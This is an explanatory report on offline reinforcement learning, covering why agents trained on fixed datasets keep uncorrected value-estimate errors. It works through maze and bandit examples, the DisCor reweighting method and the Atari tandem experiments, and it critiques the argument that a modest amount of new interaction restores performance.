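# Why agents trained on fixed datasets fail to correct their own errors, and whether new interaction restores their performance

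## Learning to act from a fixed dataset: the setting and the argument

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. Usually the program acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour, often over millions of steps. In offline reinforcement learning, the program does not act until training is over. It learns how to behave only from a fixed set of recordings of another decision-maker, such as a human operator or an older program.

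Researchers train agents on fixed datasets for practical reasons. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard tutorial, that learning by trial is expensive in robotics, dangerous in driving, and both in medicine. No clinician would let a half-trained program choose treatments, but hospitals already hold records of what physicians did and how their patients fared. A household robot could practise safely enough, but it would need to practise in a great many kitchens before its skills carried over to a new one. Old recordings might replace much of that practice. In the tutorial's example, a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers can probably learn to make an onion and carrot soup with no new practice.

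Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that developers of language models and robots now routinely train a system on fixed data first, then let it improve from experience. How much of this experience a system needs depends on what goes wrong when it learns without acting.

### A robot in a maze

A simple example is a robot in a maze of three cells, A, B and C, which lie in a row from west to east. The exit is just east of C. A door in the north wall of B opens onto a stairwell. If the robot goes through the door, it falls and the run ends.

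The robot's state is the cell it stands in. Its actions are the moves open to it there, and the reward is a number that arrives after each move: 1 for reaching the exit, 0 for anything else. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, either outright or by assigning probabilities. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

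G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount makes shorter routes to a reward more valuable. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Many methods learn a policy by way of a value function, Q(s,a). This is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A robot with correct values would need no further planning, since it could simply take the action with the highest value in every cell. A common way to learn the values is Q-learning, which adjusts one number after every move. If the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the update is

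Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η·( r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If the move ends the run, there is no next state and the target is r alone.

Take γ = 0.9 and η = 1, and start every value at zero. The first time the robot steps from C to the exit, Q(C, east) becomes 1. On the next run, the step from B to C gives Q(B, east) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the run after that, Q(A, east) becomes 0.81, so information about the exit moves back one cell per run. Murphy traces the same three numbers through a corridor of the same length.

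The robot received no reward at B, so the 0.9 there comes entirely from the estimate for C. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It greatly reduces the experience needed as long as the estimate for C is right, but if that estimate is wrong, the error is passed back to B in the same way.

A table can hold the values for three cells, but a robot that sees through a camera rarely sees the same image twice. Its designers therefore replace the table with a neural network, which outputs a value for every state and action, including those absent from its training data. The network extrapolates those values from similar cases. They are often good, which is why designers use a network, but the data contain nothing to check them against. An extrapolation error is a wrong estimate for states or actions that the data represent poorly or not at all.

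A replay buffer is a store of past moves from which training draws random batches. Each move can be used many times, and mixing moves from distant moments in a batch makes training more stable. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent DreamerV3 uses both. It acts and adds the results to its buffer, trains the world model on sequences from the buffer, trains its policy on runs that the model generates, and repeats the cycle. Because the policy trains only on generated runs, it can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts solid floor between the north door and the exit, the policy will learn to go that way.

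### Who acts, and whose data

People often confuse the distinction between online and offline learning with the one between on-policy and off-policy learning. In online learning, the agent can act in the environment during training and learn from the result. In offline learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, it cannot. On-policy methods need data produced by the current policy, whereas off-policy methods can use data from any source, such as earlier versions of the policy or a human driver's log.

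Q-learning is off-policy. Its update uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the robot actually did next, so it can learn from a replay buffer full of moves by outdated policies. Most off-policy methods still collect data while they train, as Levine and colleagues note, and their generic version of Q-learning alternates between steps that collect data and steps that train. Filling the buffer in advance and setting the number of collecting steps to zero turns the same algorithm into an offline agent. The update rule stays the same, but the buffer will never contain the consequences of anything the new policy does.

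Q-learning with a table of values and a step size that shrinks at the right rate provably converges to the optimal values if every state-action pair comes up infinitely often. An online agent can work towards that condition by occasionally taking random actions, but an offline agent whose recordings omit the north door cannot, however many times it trains on them.

### Why a policy is not a classifier

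The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy as a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs. The state is the input and the recorded action is the correct label. Behaviour cloning needs good demonstrations, but no rewards or value function.

Mislabeling a photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier sees next, but a robot that takes a wrong turn changes what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this violates the assumption behind most statistical learning, that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. A robot may agree with its demonstrator 99 times in 100 along the demonstrator's own route, but that figure is almost no guide to what it will do one step off the route. A single mistake can take it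 to a place the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely and lead it further away.

This mismatch between the data a system trained on and the data it encounters in use is called distribution shift. An agent that only imitates the recorded behaviour causes this shift by accident, whereas one that tries to improve on that behaviour causes it deliberately, because it has to act differently to do better. Levine and colleagues describe this as a matter of answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened had the operator turned left. The recordings don't directly answer such questions, and an offline agent can't try the alternative to find out.

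Errors in value estimates that would do little harm if they fell at random do a lot of harm when the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5 and their estimates scatter evenly around that figure. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is almost certainly too high. Murphy calls this maximisation bias.

### The argument

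Suppose someone steers the robot from A to the exit a thousand times, recording every move and never using the north door. An offline agent then trains on the recordings. Its estimate for going east from B settles at the correct 0.9. It has no data on going north from B, where the correct value is 0, but the network happens to output 0.95. The trained robot therefore walks to B, turns north and falls down the stairs. The error also affects the estimate for going east from A, even though the recordings include that move a thousand times. The update for A uses the highest value at B, so Q(A, east) rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 when it should be 0.81.

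An online agent with the same wrong estimate also falls down the stairs, but only once. The fall ends the run with reward 0, a single update with η = 1 lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0, and the robot goes east on the next run. (A network would correct the estimate more gradually.) The argument for interaction generalises this example in four steps.

1. A learner with a fixed dataset makes errors where coverage is poor. Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a policy will meet, so it is always relative to a policy: the thousand recordings cover the operator's route very well and a north-turning robot's route not at all. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the value of a missing or rare action can come out too high. It may do so for a while, because training was short or data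 were few, or it may do so permanently, because the dataset or the network is biased. Chen and colleagues make the parallel claim for world models, whose predictions become unreliable in states unlike the training data.

2. Acting on those errors exposes and corrects them, and a fixed dataset cannot do this. An estimate that is too high draws an online agent to exactly the place where the evidence against it lies. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, named this process corrective feedback, though they also argue that methods which bootstrap do not always benefit from it. Ostrovski and colleagues describe the loop as critically missing in the offline setting. Chen and colleagues write of self-correction and mean much the same thing, with the world model's predictions in the place of the value estimates.

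3. These uncorrected errors, not a mere lack of information, cause the shortfall. Here the argument has serious rivals. One is plain ignorance. If the recordings never show the exit, the robot may have no way of finding out that there is one, and nobody needs a theory of self-correction to explain why it fails. Another is instability in the learning method itself. Murphy describes a small problem in which every reward is zero and the method could represent the correct values exactly, and yet the estimates grow without limit. That can happen when a method combines approximate values, bootstrapping and data from another policy, and an offline agent that runs Q-learning with a neural network combines all three. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to hold the information constant, by giving an offline learner the very data from which another agent learned the task. The bolder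 version of the premise comes from Ostrovski and colleagues, who suggest as a hypothesis that interaction may be necessary as more than a means of gathering data. On their account it also counters a flexible network's tendency to extrapolate wildly into the gaps that any fixed dataset leaves.

4. A modest amount of self-generated data therefore restores performance. Self-generated data are experience collected by the policy in training, and Chen and colleagues draw this conclusion for agents with world models. The word "therefore" is doing more than it should. Even if the other premises are all true, they establish which kind of data would help and leave the quantity open. One fall was enough in a maze with one bad door. In a building with a thousand unrecorded doors, correcting one estimate may just send the robot to the next most overrated door, and the number of falls could grow large.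 "Modest" also needs a denominator, since the same number of new steps can be a tiny share of a large dataset and a big share of what an online agent would have needed to learn the task from nothing. And the premise does not make acting the only remedy. Under pessimism, which Ni and colleagues describe as the dominant design principle of offline reinforcement learning, training marks down choices that the data do not support. A pessimistic robot would walk past the north door without ever finding out about the stairs.

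## What corrective feedback is, and when acting supplies it

The robot that fell down the stairs fixed its estimate because acting on that estimate had led to the fall. Corrective feedback is the process by which acting on a wrong estimate produces the data that corrects it. Kumar and colleagues compare this to hard negative mining, in which a developer trains a classifier on the examples it gets wrong. An online agent finds such examples itself because it tries the actions it overrates.

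Many researchers call this self-correction, but the term also covers two other abilities. Chen and colleagues and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) use it for repair during training. One of the other abilities is recovery within an episode, a single run from start to finish. A robot that takes a wrong turn and walks back has recovered, although none of its parameters has changed. The robot on the stairs repaired its estimate but could not rescue the run. Conversely, an offline agent that has never repaired an estimate by acting might still recover well because its recordings show an operator straying and coming back. In a maze that Chen and colleagues used as a test, offline agents got back to familiar places after straying, but their policies then led them out again. The other ability is revision, in which a language model rereads its answer and changes the text while its parameters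 stay the same. In this report, corrective feedback means only repair during training.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent makes one choice and the run then ends, so the value of an action is simply its reward. Researchers call such one-step problems bandits, after slot machines, and call the actions arms. Action A pays 1.0, and the agent estimates it correctly. Action B pays 0.2, but the agent's estimate is 1.4. An online agent picks the highest estimate, which is B, and receives 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway towards that outcome:

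Q(B) = 1.4 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 1.4) = 0.8

A now has the highest estimate, and the agent chooses it from then on. The mistake has cost it 0.8, once.

An offline agent starts with the same estimates and a dataset that contains only A. Training confirms that A is worth 1.0 but provides no evidence about B. If a neural network holds the estimates, the estimate for B may even rise, because raising the estimates for similar actions can raise it too. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* describes this loop. The trained agent chooses B at every deployment and has lost 800 after a thousand deployments.

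The online agent's estimate for B is still four times too high because correction stopped once the error no longer affected the agent's choice. That saves effort, but the agent would have to try B again if A's reward fell below 0.8.

A third action, C, has a reward of 1.5, but the agent estimates it at 0.6. After its one bad experience with B, the online agent settles on A and never tries C, so it gets 0.5 less than it could on every choice from then on. An underestimate, unlike an overestimate, keeps the agent from trying the action and discovering the error.

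Exploration solves this. If the agent picks one of the three actions at random a tenth of the time, it will try C about once in 30 choices. The first trial raises C's estimate to 0.6 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.6) = 1.05, just above A's, and from then on the agent prefers C. Exploration is needed to correct underestimates because exploitation, which means always taking the action that currently looks best, corrects only overestimates.

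So an online agent does better to overestimate an action's value than to underestimate it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that extrapolation error can serve as a kind of exploration when the agent can act, because overestimating an unknown action leads the agent to collect data about it. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't collect that data, so the error remains. It is therefore safer for an offline agent to underestimate, which is what pessimism aims to do.

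### What exploitation leaves uncorrected

Real rewards vary, so an agent can come to underestimate a good action through bad luck alone. Psychologists and economists study this in people as the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples a disappointing option less, without avoiding it entirely. The option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive or once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

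This happens because later trials dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one. After a lucky start that averages +1, ten further trials bring the expected average down to 1/6. After an unlucky start that averages −1, the single further trial only brings it up to −2/3. The bias fades as samples accumulate. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who weigh the evidence properly, are right on average when they sample more after good results, but that in a standard case most of them still underestimate.

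*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) finds the same asymmetry in many standard bandit algorithms, where lucky estimates return to the mean and unlucky ones stay low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) narrows that result to a fixed action at a fixed time. An analyst who uses the data to decide when to stop, then reports the best-looking action, can overestimate its value. So the data an online agent collects are a biased sample of the world, and the direction of the bias depends on how someone uses them.

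*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when pure exploitation can get stuck in problems with finitely many possible reward functions. The greedy learner starts with some warm-up data, finds the reward function that best fits all its data so far, and takes the action with the highest reward under that function. It can get stuck if there is a decoy, which is an alternative reward function that gives an inferior action its true reward but ranks it as the best. In the example above, a world where C has a reward of 0.6 is a decoy for the real one. A has a reward of 1.0 in both worlds, so no number of trials of A can distinguish them.

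Slivkins and colleagues prove that if no decoy exists, the greedy learner's total loss grows only logarithmically with time. If one exists and the learner starts with a single sample of each action, it has some probability, possibly very small, of taking the decoy action forever. Background knowledge can rule decoys out. For example, if an agent is given that the best action yields 1.5, it can eliminate A, which yields 1.0. Variety in the situations an agent meets can also replace deliberate exploration, as with linear rewards, where greedy learning succeeds if the situations are diverse enough. For most of the other reward structures that Slivkins and colleagues examine, greedy learning fails on almost all problems.

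### When the target is itself an estimate

In a bandit, the environment returns the true value of whatever the agent tries. In a task with several steps, it returns only the next reward, and the agent fills in the rest of the target from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The fall down the stairs was an easy case because it ended the run at once. Suppose instead that ten cells of corridor separate the north door from the stairs, and that the agent overestimates the value of every cell. The first fall then corrects only the estimate for the last cell. The other estimates move towards their neighbours' values, which are still wrong.

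With a table of values, the correction moves back one cell per run and eventually reaches the door. Kumar and colleagues argue that with a neural network it may never get there, even though the agent is online and can try any action. Their example is a tree of seven states, with a root, two middle states and four leaves. At each state the agent goes left or right, and at a leaf it collects a reward and the run ends. The network only partly distinguishes the states, representing them as two groups, so updating one state shifts the values of the others in its group.

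1. All the values start out wrong. The agent runs from the root through a middle state to a leaf. Only the leaf has a correct target, because its target is the reward alone. The middle state moves towards a wrong leaf value, and the root moves towards a wrong middle value.

2. The agent runs again, perhaps to a different leaf. If it turns left and right equally often, four runs update the root four times, each middle state twice and each leaf once.

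3. The frequent updates near the root disturb the leaves in the same group. In the extreme case where the network must give a root and a leaf the same value, and the root has a wrong target of 1 while the leaf has a correct target of 0, the best fit to four visits and one visit is 0.8. The leaf's estimate is now badly wrong although its own data were right.

4. That leaf value becomes a target for the state above it, and the error goes round again. In the run that Kumar and colleagues draw, the values have not settled after ten iterations.

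Training in the opposite order avoids this problem. The first pass fits the leaves to their rewards, the second adds the middle states, whose targets are now correct, and the third adds the root.

To measure whether errors are shrinking, Kumar and colleagues define the value error at iteration k:

E_k = E[ |Q_k(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ], averaged over the states and actions that the current policy visits

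Here Q* is the value function of the best possible policy. A steady fall in E_k indicates that corrective feedback is working, but the measure is imperfect. In the three-action example, E_k drops from 1.2 to 0 as soon as the agent switches from B to A, even though it has not discovered C. A conference reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper also pointed out that a perfectly accurate estimate of what a mediocre policy earns still counts as an error.

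Kumar and colleagues ran the experiments in small gridworlds, where they could compute Q* exactly. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weight on each, so neither missing data nor poor exploration could explain a failure. In a bandit, the error at a state fell as visits to it increased, until little error remained. With bootstrapping, the error often rose as visits increased. More visits still brought an estimate closer to its target, but the target was wrong.

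When Kumar and colleagues weighted the transitions by how often the current policy visited them, E_k fell quickly, then levelled off well above zero. With a replay buffer, E_k fluctuated, and performance sometimes collapsed after coming close to optimal. E_k fell smoothly in both controls, one that replaced the network with a table and one that kept the network but weighted all states and actions equally. The problem therefore came from combining a network, in which updating one state's estimate changes the estimates for others, with data that depend on the policy's own behavior.

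Noisy rewards can also push a table of values away from Q* for a while, so another reviewer asked whether the problem is specific to neural networks. That noise averages out when step sizes shrink, but the errors in the gridworlds had a different source and did not.

### How slow can it get?

Kumar and colleagues also state a lower bound for trees of depth H with about 2^H states and two actions per state, where one action at one leaf gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The value function is linear in features that can represent Q* almost perfectly, and learning starts from values near zero. The learner again receives all transitions, weighted by how often its current policy, or the average of its past policies, visits them. They conclude that Q-learning under these conditions needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) steps to reach Q*, if it reaches Q* at all.

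The intuition is that discounting and the many turns along the way leave the rewarding leaf with a tiny weight, at most about γ^H, so each step picks up very little of the reward. Some values show how much depends on the discount factor:

| γ | H | γ^(−H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | about 194 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | about 23,000 |

Kumar and colleagues give a figure of about a billion for γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, which they get by including a further factor for a policy that takes every action at least 1% of the time.

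These are orders of growth rather than predicted counts, because the bound leaves out a constant. Each idealised step recomputes the targets for the whole tree and refits the function to them. A tree with H = 50 has about 10^15 states, so 194 such steps would be remarkably few. The bound doesn't measure how many times an agent must act, since the learner has every transition from the start. An offline learner with the same weights would face the same bound. The theorem describes a class of tasks in which plentiful data and a nearly adequate function are not enough, because the weights fall in the wrong places. It doesn't establish that ordinary tasks belong to that class.

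The preprint's proof also has a doubtful step. It needs an upper limit on the size of an inverted matrix, but it uses the reciprocal of the original matrix's size, which in general is a lower limit. For a plain table, the same inequality would imply exponentially slow learning, when about H steps are enough. The theorem may still be true, but the gridworld controls are better evidence.

### Reweighting the data

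The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, DisCor (short for "distribution correction"), leaves the agent's way of exploring alone and changes how much each stored transition counts in training. Ideally, a transition would count for more if its estimate is far from its target and if the update would bring it close to Q*. Nobody knows Q* during training, so DisCor trains a second network, Δ, to estimate how much error has built up:

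Δ(s,a) = |Q(s,a) − target| + γ·Δ(s′,a′)

Each transition then gets a weight proportional to exp(−γ·Δ(s′,a′)/τ), where τ is a running average of the estimated errors. A move that ends the run gets full weight because its target contains no estimate. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls to about 0.14 if the estimated error at the next state is twice τ. Training therefore concentrates first on moves near the end of a run and works backwards as the estimates there improve, like the leaf-first order in the tree. One weakness is that Δ is itself learned by bootstrapping.

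Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm, and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks. When a single policy learned ten tasks at once, the success rate with DisCor was 50% higher than with plain SAC. After 500,000 steps, the DisCor version was making progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for SAC. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a summary by the same researchers, reports an average gain of about 50% on six harder tasks learned separately. The gains were small on standard simulated walking and running tasks, which SAC already handled well, and SAC did better on one of them, Ant.

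In these tests each agent collected its own data, so a better policy may also have gathered better experience. The gridworld tests rule this out by giving every method the same transitions, and DisCor still generally beat the ordinary weightings. An online agent can therefore have the evidence it needs in its buffer and still fail to learn from it.

### Later work

Later experiments largely support the diagnosis, though one group disputes the remedy. In *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021) found that a Q-learning network's errors in a gridworld were smaller near the end of a run, as the tree example suggests. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) reports that replaying experience backwards from the goal speeds up Q-learning on goal-reaching tasks.

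Liu and colleagues also show that more accurate values don't always lead to faster learning. In their five-state example, turning left earns a reward of 2 and ends the run, while turning right earns 1 and lets the run continue. The best policy keeps turning right and collects 5 in total. DisCor gives more weight to the left turns because moves that end a run have perfectly reliable targets. Its values end up more accurate than those from unweighted training, but it takes more iterations to find the best policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights should also favour states and actions that the current policy is likely to visit. This partly restores the emphasis on the agent's own behaviour that DisCor was designed to offset.

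Errors can also spread when the agent is only evaluating a fixed policy on that policy's own data. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) describes a chain of 50 states in which training replayed the most surprising transitions most often. The errors rose sharply early in training, probably because frequent replay of the final, rewarding transition raised the network's estimates for nearby states, which made those states surprising in turn. Taking the targets from an older copy of the network reduced the spike but slowed learning.

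Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Endpoint Replay*. They recorded 1,000 transitions from a trained agent in a simulated pinball game and compared ways of learning that agent's values from the recording. After a warm-up on all the data, one learner kept only every tenth transition. Its targets then depended on states whose values it no longer updated, and its estimates diverged. Another learner kept the same number of entries, but each entry summed the rewards over ten steps and ended where the next one began. Training therefore updated the value of every state used as a target, and this learner found the correct values. A learner that kept all 1,000 transitions also found them, but more slowly.

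None of these learners acted during the comparison, so a fixed dataset can correct errors about the behaviour it records, provided that the states used as targets get updates of their own. It cannot correct an error about an action it never shows, such as B in the three-action example, and premise 2 of the argument for interaction holds for errors of that kind. But the premise is too strong in treating acting as a general remedy for errors. Acting reliably corrects an error when the agent overrates an action and the outcome arrives quickly. An underestimate may last forever unless the agent explores, and an error inherited from a later state may persist through any number of visits.

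## Offline learners given exactly the data of a successful agent

To tell whether a learner fails because its errors go uncorrected or because it lacks information, an experimenter needs two learners that receive the same data and differ only in whether they choose the actions. Psychologists ran this kind of experiment with kittens long before anyone ran it with programs.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. In each pair, one kitten walked freely. The other could not walk, but a mechanism moved it to match the first, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop on one side. *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of this research, recounts that only the kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side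 from the drop. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills depend on self-generated movement.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Walk and colleagues (1988) found that kittens that could not walk still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars on a track. The kittens that were carried in Held and Hein's experiment may just have paid less attention. This objection does not apply to a program, because the training procedure adjusts the program's network after every batch, whatever the batch contains.

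Fujimoto and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment with programs, on a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions such as joint movements. Both learned from the same buffer of data, which one agent filled by acting. The agent that didn't act did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. Training offline agents on different data did not help. Those given a million steps of much noisier, more varied behaviour still had unstable value estimates, and those given a million steps from an expert soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken.

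### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski and colleagues made the comparison stricter and repeated it on 57 Atari games. Their agents use Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network receives images of the screen and outputs a value for each joystick action. Its update moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γ·Q̄(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a′)

Here Q̄ is an older copy of the network. The current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates that action's value, which reduces maximisation bias.

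The experimenters start two such networks with different random weights. The active agent plays for 200 iterations of a million steps each, and its buffer keeps the latest million transitions. Both networks train on the same batches from that buffer, in the same order. After each iteration, both agents play separately for 500,000 steps, only to measure their scores. The tandem agent has the same architecture, algorithm and training data as the active agent, which learns the game, but it has no influence over which actions the data contain.

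The offline learner generally failed to learn what its partner learned, which Ostrovski and colleagues named the tandem effect. They found it across the 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. They also found it on four simple control tasks, five miniature Atari-like games, and three full Atari games with R2D2, a larger agent with memory.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but agreed less about the rest. After 100 million steps, they rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average across the games. In about 12 of the 57 games, the tandem agent also strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training. The disagreement over the best action may be less serious than the 75% figure suggests, because several actions often work equally well in an Atari game, so two agents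 that both play well could also disagree in many states.

The same data can be enough for the active agent but not for the tandem agent because the two start with different errors, and corrective feedback fills the shared data with corrections to the active agent's errors. If the tandem agent overrates firing in some situation, it keeps that error until the active agent happens to fire there, which may almost never happen.

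Ostrovski and colleagues proposed three causes that can act together. Bootstrapping may amplify errors, the data may rarely show the actions that the active agent rates as inferior, and the network may extrapolate badly to those actions. They varied each of these, mostly on four games: Breakout and Pong, which standard agents largely master, and Seaquest and Space Invaders, which are harder.

### Bootstrapping

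A Double-DQN target uses learned networks to choose the next action and to estimate that action's value. The tandem agent normally does both with its own networks, so an overestimate can compound. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced one or both of these parts with the active agent's version. When both are replaced, the two agents train on the same transitions with the same targets, which are good enough for the active agent to learn the game.

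Training the tandem agent with the active agent's target values almost entirely removed the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only a little. The tandem agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, where there are three actions and most mistakes do little harm. Bootstrapping had inflated the values, but this was not the main reason for the poor play.

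An agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it can play badly even if none of its estimates are wildly inflated. Suppose the best action is worth 5.0 and another is worth 4.5, but the network estimates them at 4.9 and 5.0. The agent then picks the worse action, although neither estimate is off by more than 0.5. A few such choices can lead an offline learner into situations that the active agent rarely meets, where the learner's estimates are less accurate.

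A normal update has a target only for the action that the active agent took. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the tandem network to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each recorded state. This greatly reduced the performance gap and closed it in some games, though not in others. Giving both networks identical targets for the recorded actions had helped little, so the tandem agent's main deficit seems to lie in the actions missing from the recordings. Copying another network's outputs in recorded states still leaves small errors, and it provides no targets for the new states to which those errors lead.

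### Which actions the data contain

The active agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. With ε = 0.01 and four actions to choose from, it takes each of the other three about once in 400 visits to a state. A batch of 32 transitions from that policy contains an average of 0.24 of these lower-valued actions. With ε = 0.1, the average is 2.4.

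Ostrovski and colleagues tried five values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. More random actions by the active agent substantially improved the tandem agent's relative performance, which they define as

(R_tandem − m) / (R_active − m)

where R is an agent's score and m is the lowest score that either agent had at any point. They limit the result to between 0 and 1. The ratio needs some care, because it can rise when the active agent gets worse, and an agent that acts at random more often does get worse at games that require precision.

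Randomness in the game itself left the tandem effect about the same size. This was tested in a version of Atari with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it just chose. This changes what happens to the agent without making it choose anything new. Variety in the chosen actions therefore seems to be what helps.

A larger buffer helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the tandem agent's decline without preventing it. The tandem agent sampled from the latest one, two or four million transitions, while the active agent always sampled from the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains why other researchers had successfully trained offline agents on all 200 million frames of a training run. Mixing in data that the tandem agent collected itself also narrowed the gap between the two agents.

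Ostrovski and colleagues gave the tandem agent extra updates for each update of the active agent, and its performance got worse. This is hard to explain if the tandem agent was only learning too slowly. It is consistent with the idea that the network's values for the recorded actions settle, while further updates keep disturbing its values for the other actions.

### The network and the learning rule

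The tandem agent has the same architecture as the successful agent, so its network can represent a good policy. Replacing the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, improved both agents but left their relative performance about the same.

The evidence on network size is weaker. Ostrovski and colleagues varied width and depth on small control tasks such as CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the main text, they report a smaller gap in wider networks and a larger gap in deeper ones. They suggest that wide networks are under less pressure to treat rare actions like common ones, and that deep networks are biased towards overly simple solutions. In the appendix, they report the opposite for both width and depth, but describe these results as confirming the main text. One of the two accounts is presumably a mistake, so neither relationship should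 be treated as strong evidence without a new test.

Sharing layers between the networks gave a clearer result. Ostrovski and colleagues had the two agents share the first one to four layers of the five-layer Atari network. Only the active agent's training could change the shared layers, and the tandem agent trained the rest. The tandem agent did better the more layers they shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features below it.

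Ostrovski and colleagues take this as a strong but indirect hint that the freedom to extrapolate causes the problem, but better features could also explain the result. The shared layers come from an agent that chose its own data, so the tandem agent inherits features that corrective feedback has already shaped. The experiment reduces the tandem agent's freedom to extrapolate and improves its features at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects.

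The learning rule also matters. Ostrovski and colleagues paired an active Double-DQN agent with a tandem agent that used QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of possible returns for each action rather than only the average. The tandem agent matched its partner in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but in the other two games it did worse than an ordinary tandem agent or became unstable. So in Space Invaders and Breakout, the recorded data was enough for an offline learner to play as well as the active agent, and the ordinary tandem agent failed because of how it used that data.

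### Training a good policy on its own behaviour

In the basic experiment, the two agents start with different weights, and training might magnify that difference. To remove it, Ostrovski and colleagues ran a forked version, in which they trained one agent normally for 25, 50 or 100 iterations and then copied it exactly. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play for the rest of the 200 iterations.

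In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly, even though it already played well and only had to maintain that level. It had an unlimited supply of training data, generated by the same policy it started with.

Suppose the robot in the stairwell maze starts with correct values, including 0 for going north from B and 0.9 for going east, and then trains indefinitely on runs that always go east. If the values are stored in a table, the value for north stays at 0 because no update changes it. In a network, the same weights produce both values, so each update for east can also change the value for north, and the data contain nothing to correct it. If the value for north drifts above 0.9, the robot goes north and falls down the stairs.

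The speed of the collapse depended on the data. When the experimenters froze the buffer instead of the policy, the copy trained on a million transitions from many successive versions of the agent, and it declined more slowly. In another variant, the original agent repeatedly learned for a million steps and then returned to its weights at the fork. The copy did better on this endless but more varied stream than on data from a frozen policy, though not clearly better than on the frozen buffer. Making the frozen agent act at random more often also helped the copy keep its performance. Because the frozen agent no longer learns, the extra randomness cannot harm its training, so the copy's scores are more directly comparable.

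Ostrovski and colleagues then removed bootstrapping in two steps. They first trained the copy with SARSA, which uses the value of the action actually taken next instead of the highest value available. They then trained it by regression, using the return that followed each recorded action as the target. Regression uses no learned targets and no maximum over actions. It estimates the return the frozen policy earns after each action. If these estimates were exact for every action, an agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would do at least as well as the frozen policy.

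The regression reduced the error on the recorded behaviour, but the copy's play still collapsed, about as badly as in the other forked experiments, because its estimates for rarely recorded actions were poor and some were too high. The copied weights might have been too specialised for playing to be a good starting point for evaluation, so Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the regression with a freshly initialised network. That network also reached a low error on the recorded behaviour, but it never played better than random.

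This is the strongest evidence for premise 3 of the argument for interaction, that uncorrected errors cause the shortfall. The agent began as a good player, so ignorance of the task cannot explain its collapse. The runaway growth that Murphy describes cannot explain it either, because that growth requires bootstrapping. The remaining explanation is that the network's estimates go wrong where the data are sparse, and the policy acts on those estimates.

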